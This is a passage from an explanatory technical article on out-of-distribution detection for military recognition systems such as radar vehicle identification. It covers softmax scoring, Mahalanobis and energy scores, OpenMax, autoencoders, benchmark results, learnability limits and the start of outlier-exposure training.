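# Out-of-distribution detection in military AI: new vehicle types, unusual flight profiles and unknown jamming techniques

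## Known and unknown inputs to military recognition systems

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the automatic flagging of inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Some military models identify vehicles in radar or infrared images, a task called automatic target recognition (ATR). Others classify aircraft by their flight paths, or identify the kind of jamming that disturbs a radar or radio link. The models learn from examples that people have labelled, and developers fix the list of labels before a system enters service. New vehicles, flight patterns and jamming techniques keep appearing afterwards, and the system will assign them one of its existing labels, often with a high confidence value. An OOD detector gives each input a novelty score, which measures how unfamiliar it is, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

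Eric Heim and Cole Frank of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that works with the US Department of Defense, open SEI's *Out of Distribution Detection* with a surveillance system that learned to identify vehicles in the desert. In a snowy mountain region, the system begins to mistake civilian vehicles for military targets. They describe this as typical of the problems they meet in their work, but give no figures. They also explain why "out of distribution" is hard to define exactly. Most of the distributions that statisticians use, such as the bell curve, give every value some probability, however small, so it is rarely useful to reserve the term for inputs that had zero probability of appearing in the training data. Under two looser definitions, an input is out of distribution if it comes from a source so different that the model performs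 unexpectedly on it, or if it is extremely improbable given the training data, as a tank moving at 200 miles per hour would be.

### Why a classifier must choose a known label

For example, a neural network that classifies vehicles as tanks, armoured personnel carriers or trucks produces one raw number, called a logit, per type for each image. The softmax formula turns these logits into values that sum to one. The softmax value for "tank" is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the tank logit, divided by the sum of the same expression over all three types. If an image of a known tank yields logits of 12, 8 and 7, the value for "tank" is 0.976, and the other two types share the remaining 0.024.

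Suppose the sensor then records a mobile rocket launcher, a type that had no label in training, and the logits are 2, −2 and −3. The evidence for every type is far weaker than it was for the tank, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and these are the same. The value for "tank" is therefore 0.976 again. Because the system always picks the type with the highest value, it labels the launcher a tank. A minimum softmax value would not help in this example, because any minimum that accepts the tank also accepts the launcher.

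Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, trace the problem partly to training, which rewards accurate outputs but not well-calibrated probabilities. They write that there is no particular reason to trust a score of 99.9% more than one of 95%. Adding a fourth output for "none of the above" rarely works, they explain, because the model would have to learn that class from examples, and developers do not have data that represents everything it would have to cover.

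A classifier's confidence can even rise as inputs become less like its training data. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) illustrates this with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, that separates bicycles from airplanes by a flat boundary. Its confidence is low near the boundary and increases with distance from it, so an unknown object far out on the airplane side is classified as an airplane with high confidence. For the same reason, rejecting ambiguous inputs gives little protection against unknown objects. Such a rule would reject an image halfway between tank and carrier but accept the rocket launcher, with its score of 0.976.

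Open-set recognition is the task of naming the known classes correctly while labelling everything else "unknown". Mahdavi and Carvalho describe how Scheirer and colleagues first formalised it. A classifier divides up a space of possible inputs, and part of the region it labels "tank" lies far from any tank in the training data. The "open space risk" is the size of that remote part relative to the whole region. Training should minimise the open space risk plus a weighted measure of the errors on the training data. The weight matters because a border drawn tightly around the training examples of "tank" excludes rocket launchers but also tanks seen from angles missing from the training data.

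### New classes and new conditions

An input can be unfamiliar because of a class shift or a condition shift. In a class shift, the object or signal is of a kind that was not among the training labels. In a condition shift, a known kind of object or signal appears under new conditions, such as a different angle, paint, weather or sensor. Researchers mostly call these semantic shift and covariate shift.

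The formal definitions agree on condition shift but differ on class shift. In condition shift, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines class shift as a change in the labels while the distribution of inputs stays constant. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes instead that a change in the labels naturally changes the inputs too. The second account suits military sensing better, because a detector has only the input and could not detect a new tank whose images were distributed exactly like those of an old one.

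Unknown inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the known classes, from near OOD (such as a new armoured vehicle that looks like a known one) to far OOD (such as random noise). The examples below are illustrative and do not come from any test.

| | Condition shift | Class shift, near | Class shift, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | A known tank from a steeper angle | A tank type absent from training | A farm building |
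| Flights | A known airliner's approach in a strong crosswind | An attack drone at a light aircraft's speed and height | A flock of birds |
| Jamming | A known jamming signal at much lower power | A familiar frequency sweep that follows a new curve | A replay of the radar's own pulse, where every training class was noise |

Open-set recognition has mostly dealt with near unknowns. According to *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), its methods implicitly assume a fairly small gap between known and unknown classes. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) similarly describes the early work as a search for unknowns that share the style of the training data. Some test sets grade unknowns by difficulty. The Semantic Shift Benchmark, for example, has an "Easy" and a "Hard" set, based on how similar in meaning the unknown categories are to the known ones (*A Unified Survey on Anomaly,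 Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). Similarity of meaning is an uncertain guide for military sensors, because an object from a very different category, such as an inflatable decoy, may be built to resemble a tank.

A recognition system should still identify a known tank seen from a new angle, but it should flag a new type of tank as unknown. Wang and colleagues describe a tension between being robust to a condition shift, such as a new angle, and being able to detect it, and they propose a measure called "Outlier-Aware Accuracy" that accounts for both. A single novelty score cannot reliably separate known tanks from new types, because a known tank in an unusual position may well look less familiar than a new type in an ordinary one. How often this happens depends on how much a change in conditions alters the signal, and in radar the effect is large.

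### Radar images and the MSTAR collection

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes that the sensor gathers along its path. It works at night and in nearly all weather. The image looks little like a photograph because it records how strongly each part of a scene scatters microwaves back. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that even a small change in azimuth (the compass direction from which the radar views the vehicle) or depression angle (how steeply it looks down) may alter which points on a vehicle dominate its echo. Images of the same vehicle can then differ more, and images of different vehicles can become harder to tell apart.

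The usual test set for target recognition in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US defence research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. It holds 14,557 images of ten types of military vehicle. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies on SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR and that accuracy on its basic test has reached nearly 99%. They consider it too easy. The vehicles stand in the centre of the image on open grass, most of the public images come from depression angles of 15 and 17 degrees, and the background correlates with the vehicle type, so a classifier can score well partly by recognising the background. A high score on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier will perform under other conditions.

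Their own collection has 194,324 images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. All 40 types appear in training and only the conditions change, so the effect of condition shift can be measured directly. The figures below are for ConvNeXt, one of the best of the ten image classifiers they compared.

| Condition in the test | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 68,091 | 96.0% |
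| New radar frequency band | 27,711 | 88.4% |
| New polarisation (orientation of the radar wave) | 24,361 | 83.1% |
| Steeper depression angles | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| Cluttered scenes after training on open ground | 19,584 | 16.5% |
| New azimuths | 18,636 | 21.1% |

The harder tests came with less training data, which might explain part of the fall in accuracy but cannot explain most of it. The classifiers for new polarisations and for steeper angles learned from the same number of images, yet their results differ by 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell further with larger changes in angle. After training at 15 degrees, it was 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 degrees and 21.3% at 60 degrees. None of the ten methods exceeded 33.6% on the cluttered scenes or 29.0% on the new azimuths.

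These results complicate the rule that a system should recognise a known vehicle in new conditions. If the label will be wrong four times out of five, flagging the image is better than naming the vehicle, even though the vehicle type is known. Heim and Frank's working definition, under which an input is OOD when the model performs unexpectedly on it, would count such images as OOD, whereas a definition by class would not. Two detectors are therefore comparable only if their testers treated condition shifts in the same way. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists denoising the input, discarding it and retraining the model as responses to different kinds of shift. A useful flag would thus show an operator whether the vehicle or only the view of it is unfamiliar, which a novelty score alone does not do.

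### How researchers measure a detector

From here on, detectors accept known inputs and flag unknown ones, and a higher novelty score means a less familiar input. Papers differ on the direction of the score. For many of the scores that Wang and colleagues compare, including the highest softmax value, a high number means "known".

Suppose that a detector gives these novelty scores to five known and five unknown inputs:

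| Inputs | Novelty scores |
|---|---|
| Known | 10, 15, 20, 30, 60 |
| Unknown | 18, 50, 70, 80, 90 |

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random unknown input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Five known and five unknown inputs make 25 pairs. The unknown input with a score of 18 outranks two known inputs, the one with 50 outranks four, and the other three each outrank all five. The unknown input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

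FPR95 is the share of unknowns that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. With only five known inputs, the threshold has to accept all of them, since four would be only 80%. It must therefore be just above 60, which also lets through the unknowns with scores of 18 and 50, so FPR95 is 40%. The same detector can do fairly well on one measure and poorly on the other.

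A single awkward known input can affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. Suppose the known input that scored 60 is a tank seen from an unusual angle, and a better detector gives it 28. AUROC would rise only from 0.84 to 0.88, while FPR95 would fall from 40% to 20%.

The second measure, FPR95, causes confusion because papers define "positive" differently. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and a positive here is an input accepted as known. Some papers treat unknowns as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of unknowns. That figure would be 60% on the original ten scores, so readers need to check which convention a paper uses before comparing results.

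Wang and colleagues used the highest softmax value as a score for detecting unknown inputs among small everyday photographs. The average AUROC was 0.934 when the unknowns came from other image collections and 0.889 when they were held-back categories from standard open-set tests. Softmax values therefore fall for many unfamiliar inputs, but not reliably. In the hardest open-set test, the AUROC was 0.798. The unknowns' similarity to the known classes probably does not fully explain this result, because the classifier in that test also identified its known classes less accurately, at 83.4% compared with more than 95% in the others.

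### What sets the military case apart

Labelled examples are scarce and take a lot of work to produce. The *ATRNet-STAR* team needed nearly two years for its collection, including six months of data gathering by eight people and about four months of annotation by fourteen, and it could place the vehicles where it wanted, which nobody can do with an opponent's newest tank. Liu and colleagues also name data sensitivity as an obstacle to large open collections. States have reason to keep a vehicle's radar signature (the characteristic pattern of its echoes) secret, so the types that most need a label are the least likely to have training images. Heim and Frank note that with little labelled data it is difficult to say where the training distribution ends, and hence what lies outside it.

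Both kinds of detection error are harmful. When a detector accepts an unknown input as known, the operator receives a confident but wrong identification, which in the snow example makes a civilian vehicle a target. When it flags a known tank as unknown, the operator loses an identification that the system could have supplied, perhaps when there is no time to check by other means. Detectors also have to work with limited computing power, because many of these systems must run on small devices near the front.

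Heim and Frank regard OOD detection as a last line of defence, behind thorough testing and monitors for known kinds of failure. They argue that every detector rests on assumptions about what counts as normal, and that developers can seldom verify these assumptions for all the places where a system may operate. In most civilian uses, inputs that expose a wrong assumption arise by chance, but in war an opponent may also craft inputs to deceive the classifier and its detector at once.

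## How a detector scores an input

A detector uses a fixed rule to give each input a novelty score, and the rule contains the detector's assumptions about what is normal. Most rules are post-hoc, meaning they use numbers from an already trained classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) explains that such scores work with any classifier, leave its accuracy on known classes unchanged, and need no retraining or examples of unknown inputs.

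A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which its final layer converts into one logit per class. Some detection scores use the logits, some use the features and some combine the two. Others need an additional model, such as one that tries to rebuild the input.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest novelty score is one minus the highest softmax value. If the classifier gives "tank" a value of 0.98, the score is 0.02. *SABRE* (2026) describes this as the earliest post-hoc score and still the most cited. As in the earlier rocket launcher example, weak evidence for every class can produce the same score as strong evidence for one.

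Two other scores keep the information that softmax discards. The maximum logit score is the highest logit with its sign reversed. The energy score uses all the logits, so for logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ it is −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃). Energy is very negative when there is strong evidence for any class, and closer to zero or above when the evidence for every class is weak.

| Logits (tank, carrier, truck) | Highest softmax value | Highest logit | Energy |
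|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1, 0) | 0.9995 | 9 | −9.0 |
| (2, −6, −7) | 0.9995 | 2 | −2.0 |
| (9, 9, 0) | 0.50 | 9 | −9.7 |

In the top row, e⁹ is about 8,103 and the other two terms add less than 4, so the logarithm of the sum is just above 9. In the middle row, the sum is 7.39 and its logarithm is 2.0. A threshold of −5 on the energy would accept the top input and flag the middle one, although their softmax values are identical.

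The bottom row is an input that looks equally like a tank and a carrier. It is the most novel of the three by softmax score but the most familiar by energy, because there is strong evidence for two known classes. Softmax is therefore useful for finding doubtful labels, while energy is better for finding inputs that match no known class. ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters the input before scoring. The division alone would not separate the top two rows, because the gaps between logits would still be the same in both.

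All three scores fail when an unknown object produces strong evidence for a known class. A launcher with logits of (9, 1, 0) is indistinguishable from the tank in the top row by any calculation on logits. Nor does the advantage of energy over softmax always hold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) compared the scores on classifiers that learned to recognise birds in successive batches of species, or tasks. These are the AUROC values for its basic classifier:

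| Score | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 0.793 | 0.774 | 0.796 |
| Highest logit | 0.842 | 0.809 | 0.781 |
| Energy | 0.838 | 0.799 | 0.734 |

The energy score beat the softmax score by more than four percentage points with five tasks but trailed it by six with twenty. Developers who add vehicle types to a classifier in stages would have to recheck their choice of score after each addition.

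### Distances in feature space

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies. Developers first run the training images through the network. They then calculate the mean of the features, μ, for each class and usually one covariance matrix, Σ, shared by all classes. This matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new input with features x, the distance to a class is the square root of (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), and the novelty score is the distance to the nearest class.

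Suppose a network has only two features, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the mean for "tank" is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are √(2²/4) = 1 and √(2²/0.25) = 4, which is how many standard deviations each point lies from the mean. If the first feature tracked echo brightness and the second tracked vehicle shape, the detector would accept an unusually bright tank and flag an object of the wrong shape. Many versions leave out the square root and would give 1 and 16, which does not change the order.

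The method assumes that the features of each class form a single cloud around their mean. A vehicle whose radar image changes sharply with azimuth may form several clusters instead, and an unknown vehicle whose features fall between them would get a low novelty score. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate from little data, since 256 features have 32,896 distinct variances and covariances. Researchers have proposed two corrections. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the input's distance from the training data as a whole, so that variation common to all classes counts for less. Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to the same length before fitting.

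The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The detector scales the features of every reference image to length one and stores them. It then scales the features of a new input in the same way and uses their distance to the k-th nearest stored neighbour as the novelty score, where k might be 1, 10 or 100.

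Scaling to length one also removes information about how strong the features are. The features (4, 0) and (0.4, 0) both become (1, 0), so an object that triggers the right features only faintly looks like a perfect match. The energy score would often flag such an input, because faint features tend to produce small logits. The detector must also store the reference features and search them for each new input, which uses memory and time on a small device.

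### OpenMax and ViM

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, adds an "unknown" output to a classifier without needing unknown training examples. For each known class, developers average the logits of the training images that the classifier labelled correctly, and measure how far each image's logits lie from that average. They then fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest of these distances. For a new input at distance d from the average, the curve gives a value w = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), where the constants τ, λ and κ come from the fit. The value is near 0 when the distance is ordinary for the class and near 1 when it exceeds nearly all of the largest training distances.

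OpenMax then moves the share w of the class's logit to the unknown output and applies softmax to the revised list. If the logits are (2, −6, −7) and the input is so far from the average tank that w is 0.95, "tank" keeps a logit of 0.1 and "unknown" receives 1.9. Softmax then gives "unknown" 0.86 and "tank" 0.14, whereas softmax on the original logits gives "tank" 0.9995. The full method also reduces the logits of the next-ranked classes, by smaller shares. The fit depends on a handful of extreme images per class, so one mislabelled image or odd viewing angle can alter the curve considerably. OpenMax cannot flag an unknown vehicle whose logits lie close to those of the average tank.

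Virtual-logit matching (ViM), which Haoqi Wang and colleagues published in 2022, combines features and logits. The features of the training images vary mainly along a limited number of directions, which developers can find by principal component analysis. The residual is the part of a new input's features that lies outside these directions. ViM multiplies the length of the residual, r, by a constant α and treats the result as the logit of an extra class. Developers choose α so that, over the training images, the average extra logit equals the average highest logit. The novelty score is the softmax value of the extra class, which ranks inputs in the same order as αr plus the energy.

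If the average highest logit is 9 and the average residual is 3, then α is 3. A known tank with logits of (9, 1, 0) and a residual of 3 has a combined score of 3 × 3 − 9 = 0. A launcher with the same logits but a residual of 5 has a score of 3 × 5 − 9 = 6. ViM can therefore separate two inputs that have the same score under any method that uses only logits. It has no such advantage if the launcher differs from the tank only along directions in which known vehicles also vary.

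### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately on the same classes, usually from different random starting values. The networks' outputs should be similar for known inputs and differ for unknown ones. The difference is usually measured using entropy, which is zero when a network puts all its softmax value on one class and highest when it spreads the value evenly. The novelty score is the entropy of the averaged outputs minus the average entropy of the individual outputs.

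Suppose two networks choose between "tank" and "truck". If both give each label 0.5, both outputs mark the image as ambiguous. The entropy of the average output and the average of the individual entropies are both 0.69, and subtracting the second from the first gives a disagreement of zero. If one network gives "tank" a value of 1 and the other gives "truck" a value of 1, the average output is again 0.5 for each label, but the individual entropies are zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. Unlike a single softmax output, an ensemble can thus distinguish an ambiguous image from one on which the networks have no common basis for a decision.

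Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that disagreement between networks reflects a lack of training data on the known classes. Unlimited data on those classes would settle the networks' parameters and end the disagreement, but unknown inputs would still exist. A simple experiment supports their argument. They estimated the uncertainty in the final layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks, and detection became worse as the amount of training data grew. The argument is less convincing for an ensemble of full networks, because networks that agree on every known input can still differ on other inputs, although nothing guarantees that they will. An ensemble also needs several times the computing power of a single network.

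### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short internal code, then rebuilds the input from that code. Developers train it only on known inputs, expecting it to rebuild unknown ones badly. The novelty score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version, summed or averaged over all pixels or signal samples. The method needs no class labels, but it fails when an unknown input is simple enough, or similar enough to the known ones, for the autoencoder to rebuild it well.

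In *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar*, Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023) tested the idea with a small indoor radar. A walking person was the only known class, and the unknowns included fans, a toy car, vacuum cleaners and swinging laundry. A plain autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.754. When they divided each radar image into four patches and rebuilt each patch separately, the AUROC rose to 0.888. A score calculated from the internal codes alone, with a formula similar to the energy score, reached 0.907.

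Established scores applied to ordinary classifiers gave AUROC values from 0.08 to 0.899, depending on the score and the network. The comparison put these scores at a disadvantage because the classifiers had learned only one class and had no others to distinguish it from. Even so, the best of these scores came within a percentage point of the new method.

A radar receiver records each sample as a complex number, which contains the echo's strength and phase (its position within the wave cycle). Changes in phase from pulse to pulse reveal the Doppler shift, and hence how fast an object is approaching or receding. If an autoencoder's reconstruction error ignored phase, −1 would count as a perfect reconstruction of 1 because both have the same strength. Squared error calculated on the complex numbers captures the phase difference, giving an error of 4.

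Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, built a variational autoencoder that uses complex numbers throughout. A variational autoencoder produces a mean and a spread for each element of its internal code, then rebuilds the input from a random draw. The complex version adds a quantity that describes how the real and imaginary parts vary in relation to each other. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a weighted penalty that grows as the codes depart from a standard bell curve. The novelty score is the squared reconstruction error summed over 16 Doppler bins, each covering a narrow range of speeds.

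The training data contained only sea clutter (echoes from the waves) and receiver noise, so every target counts as unknown. A flag therefore means only that something is present, not that it is a new type of vessel. The study also tested whitening, a step that estimates from neighbouring ranges how the clutter varies and rescales the signal so that this variation is equal in all directions. The Mahalanobis distance makes the same correction in feature space.

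The autoencoder was compared with an adaptive normalised matched filter, a conventional detector that estimates the clutter from nearby echoes and then looks for the expected Doppler pattern of a target. All detectors had a false-alarm rate of 1%. In simulated clutter with occasional strong spikes and added receiver noise, the autoencoder matched the filter's detection rate with signals 2 to 3 decibels weaker (3 decibels is a factor of two in power). On two recordings of real sea clutter from South Africa, the autoencoder did better than the filter at most speeds, particularly after whitening. Without whitening, it did clearly worse near zero Doppler, where echoes from slow targets overlap with the strongest clutter.

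Rouzoumka and colleagues then combined the autoencoder with the conventional filter. They converted each detector's score into a p-value, the share of clutter-only samples with a score at least as high, and added the logarithms of the two p-values with adjustable weights. After whitening, the combination needed 1 to 2 decibels less signal than the filter alone at zero Doppler on one recording, and 0.5 to 1 decibel less on the other. Without whitening, one version of the combination did slightly worse than the filter on the second recording. The autoencoder is a useful addition to a conventional detector, but the evidence does not support using it as a replacement.

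An earlier paper, *Latent-space metrics for Complex-Valued VAE out-of-distribution detection under radar clutter* (Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues, 2025), compared reconstruction error with two scores that use such an autoencoder's internal code. On real clutter, reconstruction error was the best score on average except at zero Doppler, where it deteriorated markedly and the Mahalanobis distance between codes performed better. A score based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, was the weakest under all conditions.

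### Why generative models can rate unknown inputs as likely

A generative model learns the distribution of the training data and can assign a probability density to any new input. A detector can flag inputs with a low density, but it may miss unknown inputs because such models sometimes give them a higher density than known ones.

One explanation is that the point of highest probability density may be quite unlike typical data. For example, an input might consist of 256 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest where all 256 numbers are zero, about e¹²⁸ times the density at a typical input, yet an input close to all zeros practically never occurs. A detector that flagged only low densities would therefore accept an all-zero input and rate it more normal than any other.

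Li and colleagues add that an input's density among known inputs does not measure how likely the input is to be unknown. A detector would have to compare that density with the input's density among unknown inputs, which a model of the known data does not provide. Density also depends on how developers record the data, so a switch from power to decibels can change which radar images have the highest density, although the ratio of the two densities would stay the same.

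In one example, known values come from a bell curve around 0 and unknown values from one around 2, both with variance 1. The most accurate model of the known data is centred on 0, and flagging values far from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. If developers move the model's centre far to the left, it fits the known data very poorly, but detection improves to 0.921 because the score now increases from left to right and the unknowns lie to the right. If the unknowns had been around −2, this shifted model would have an AUROC of 0.079. The best score therefore depends on where the unknowns are, which developers cannot learn from the known data.

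*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) argues that errors in the estimated densities are a more plausible cause of these failures than unknown inputs that truly lie in dense regions. If this is right, better models should be better detectors. The experiments by Li and colleagues give little support to this prediction. Larger models of face photographs that fitted their training data better were not consistently better at detecting other images. Li and colleagues also took the distribution behind the Mahalanobis score and replaced its estimated covariance, step by step, with the simplest possible one. Detection improved at every step. In that test, the plain distance, which treats (2, 0) and (0, 2) alike, was the better score.

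### Scores from vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from captioned images to represent images and text in the same feature space. To classify an image, it compares the image's features with those of each class name. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) describes the common formula, which starts with the cosine similarity between image and name. This similarity is 1 if their features point in the same direction. The model divides it by a small constant (0.01 in the paper's tests) and uses the result as the logit for that name. The highest softmax value can then serve as a score, as it does for an ordinary classifier.

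This score has the usual weakness of softmax, which is that it can be high even when the input belongs to none of the known classes. If an image of a launcher has a similarity of 0.30 to "tank" and 0.22 to "truck", the softmax value for "tank" is 0.9997. NegLabel therefore adds names of things outside the known classes, applies softmax to the whole list, and uses the known names' total share as its score. If developers add "rocket launcher" and the image has a similarity of 0.32 to that phrase, the known names' share falls to 0.12 and the detector can flag the image.

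This approach is attractive for military use because analysts may be able to describe a weapon long before they have images of it to train on. However, its success depends on the list of names. NegLabel takes its list from a dictionary and keeps the words least similar to the known classes, which could exclude the near unknowns that matter most. Another method, EOE, uses a language model to suggest plausible unknown categories. Both methods also need a model that can interpret the sensor's data, and models trained on captioned photographs may be of little help with radar images.

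### What recent comparisons found

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc scores on eight image classifiers. Their unknowns were 655 photographs from ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 everyday categories. The collection's creators had labelled each photograph with one of these categories, but later checks showed that it belonged to none. For instance, one photograph labelled as an electric ray shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. More than half of the photographs show a close relative of the category on their original label.

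The best combination of classifier and score had an FPR95 of 64.4%, so it accepted nearly two thirds of the unknowns. With the weakest classifier, the best score accepted 80.2%. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance performed best for six of the eight classifiers, but they beat the runner-up by only 2.8 percentage points on the best classifier and 2.1 on the weakest. When Rozumnyi and colleagues included vision-language models, no combination achieved an FPR95 below 51%.

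The test is deliberately hard, since it consists of images that had already misled human labellers. For one of the strongest classifiers, the best FPR95 was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier set of unknowns that its creators also checked by hand. The results therefore have little bearing on detecting farm buildings or random noise. They are more relevant to a new variant of a known tank, where the choice among existing scores seems to matter less than the difficulty of the unknowns.

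Combining scores has not clearly solved the problem. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that combining several scores consistently beat using a single score on standard tests. Li and colleagues found that adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores together helped some classifiers on images of textures but had no clear advantage on two other sets of unknowns. ViM did not consistently beat the simpler scores either.

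*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) gives a reason to distrust some of the reported gains. Developers often fit the weights of a combination on several sets of unknown images, then test it on other images from the same sets. This guards against memorising individual images, but the combination may still learn the peculiarities of those sets. When the study left an entire set out of the fitting, more elaborate combinations no longer improved the results on that set. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set did not inflate the results in this way. For military users, a fitted combination is therefore credible only if its developers tested it on a type of unknown that they did not use in the fitting.

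### Whether the scores measure novelty

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot fix these methods, because classifiers learn only what separates the known classes from one another. Feature-based scores measure whether an input produces unusual features, and logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain which known label to choose, but neither directly measures whether the input comes from outside the training distribution.

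Their simplest experiment used a network that had learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Dogs were the unknown class. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so it gave both almost the same features. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A military classifier could fail for the same reason. If tracks and wheels are enough to separate the known tanks from the known trucks, training does not require the network to represent the launch tubes that identify a new vehicle. If the features omit the tubes, a score that uses only features or logits cannot detect them.

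One paper estimated how much information the features lack by training a simple classifier directly on the features of both known and unknown images, which a real detector could never do. Even with this help, and with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC fell more than 5% short of a perfect score on a difficult set of unknowns. The paper calls this error irreducible, which slightly overstates the result, because the classifier could draw only flat boundaries and a curved one might have done better.

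The detector may also be unable to identify useful features that are present. Using only the most informative directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that best revealed one set of unknowns worsened detection of other sets.

Logit scores misclassified both known and unknown images. Many known photographs show several objects and so have several correct labels, which makes a classifier uncertain about them. The AUROC for telling such photographs from unknown ones was only about 0.6. Classifiers were also often confident about unknown images. The average FPR95 of the logit scores across 14 models exceeded 60%.

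The criticism correctly explains why the scores fail, but they can still be useful. Unusual features and weak evidence often accompany novelty, which is why even the softmax score did well on unknowns from other image collections in tests by Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training on many classes generally helps, since a network that has to separate more classes must represent more of the differences between them. They mainly recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from another distribution. That requires some knowledge of the other distribution, which developers lack when an opponent introduces a new weapon.

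A classifier can still label an input correctly when its novelty score is high. In one test by Rainey and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour score flagged 92% of a set of simulated radar images of known vehicles as novel, but the classifier had labelled 92% of the flagged images correctly.

### When OOD detection can be learned

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no method can guarantee better results than guessing without some assumption about the unknown inputs. Any useful detector accepts most known inputs, so it will also accept unknown inputs that resemble the ones it accepts. Every detector therefore fails on some set of unknown inputs.

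*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Zhen Fang and colleagues, 2022) formally defines what it means to learn OOD detection from only labelled examples of known classes. OOD detection is learnable over a range of situations if the learner's expected error approaches the lowest possible error in every one of them as the number of examples grows. The error counts both wrong labels for known inputs and failures to flag unknown ones.

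Researchers have proved that a learner can't reliably find the best detector from known inputs alone in several broad cases, including many in which known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose a known truck and an unknown launcher can produce the same radar image. The detector should accept the image if launchers are rare and flag it if they are common. But the training data contain only known vehicles and are identical in both situations, so the learner will produce the same detector for both. That detector will be wrong in one of them, however many truck images are in the training data.

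Learning can also fail when known and unknown inputs never overlap. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, detectors of limited complexity cannot separate known from unknown correctly in every situation. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the two groups don't overlap and the detectors are flexible enough, the training data can eventually include every known input, and the detector can flag everything else. Digital images are finite in number, but there are too many for this result to help much in practice. A radar image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 levels of brightness has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with nearly 10,000 digits.

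A detector can still work well against particular unknowns, because these theorems concern guarantees across all situations in a range. But its success depends on an assumption that no one can confirm from the known data. The energy score works if unknown objects produce weak evidence for every class, and the Mahalanobis distance works if unknown objects differ in features that rarely vary among known objects. A new vehicle with the same turret, tracks and dimensions as an old one may meet neither condition.

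## Training with examples of what should be rejected

In outlier exposure, developers train a classifier on its labelled classes and also on other inputs, called outliers, for which it should produce low-confidence predictions. These examples make the detector less dependent on untestable assumptions about unknown inputs. The outliers need no labels, but they must not belong to any known class. They are usually not the unknowns that the system will meet in use, so the method works only if what the classifier learns from them generalises to new inputs.

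### The two parts of the loss

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For an ordinary classifier, the loss on a labelled image is −ln p_y, where p_y is the softmax value of the correct label. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second term for the outliers:

loss = average of −ln p_y(x) over labelled images x + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ ln p_k(x′) over outliers x′

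The sum runs over all K classes, and λ sets the weight of the second term. For each outlier, this term reaches its minimum, ln K, when every class has the same softmax value, 1/K.

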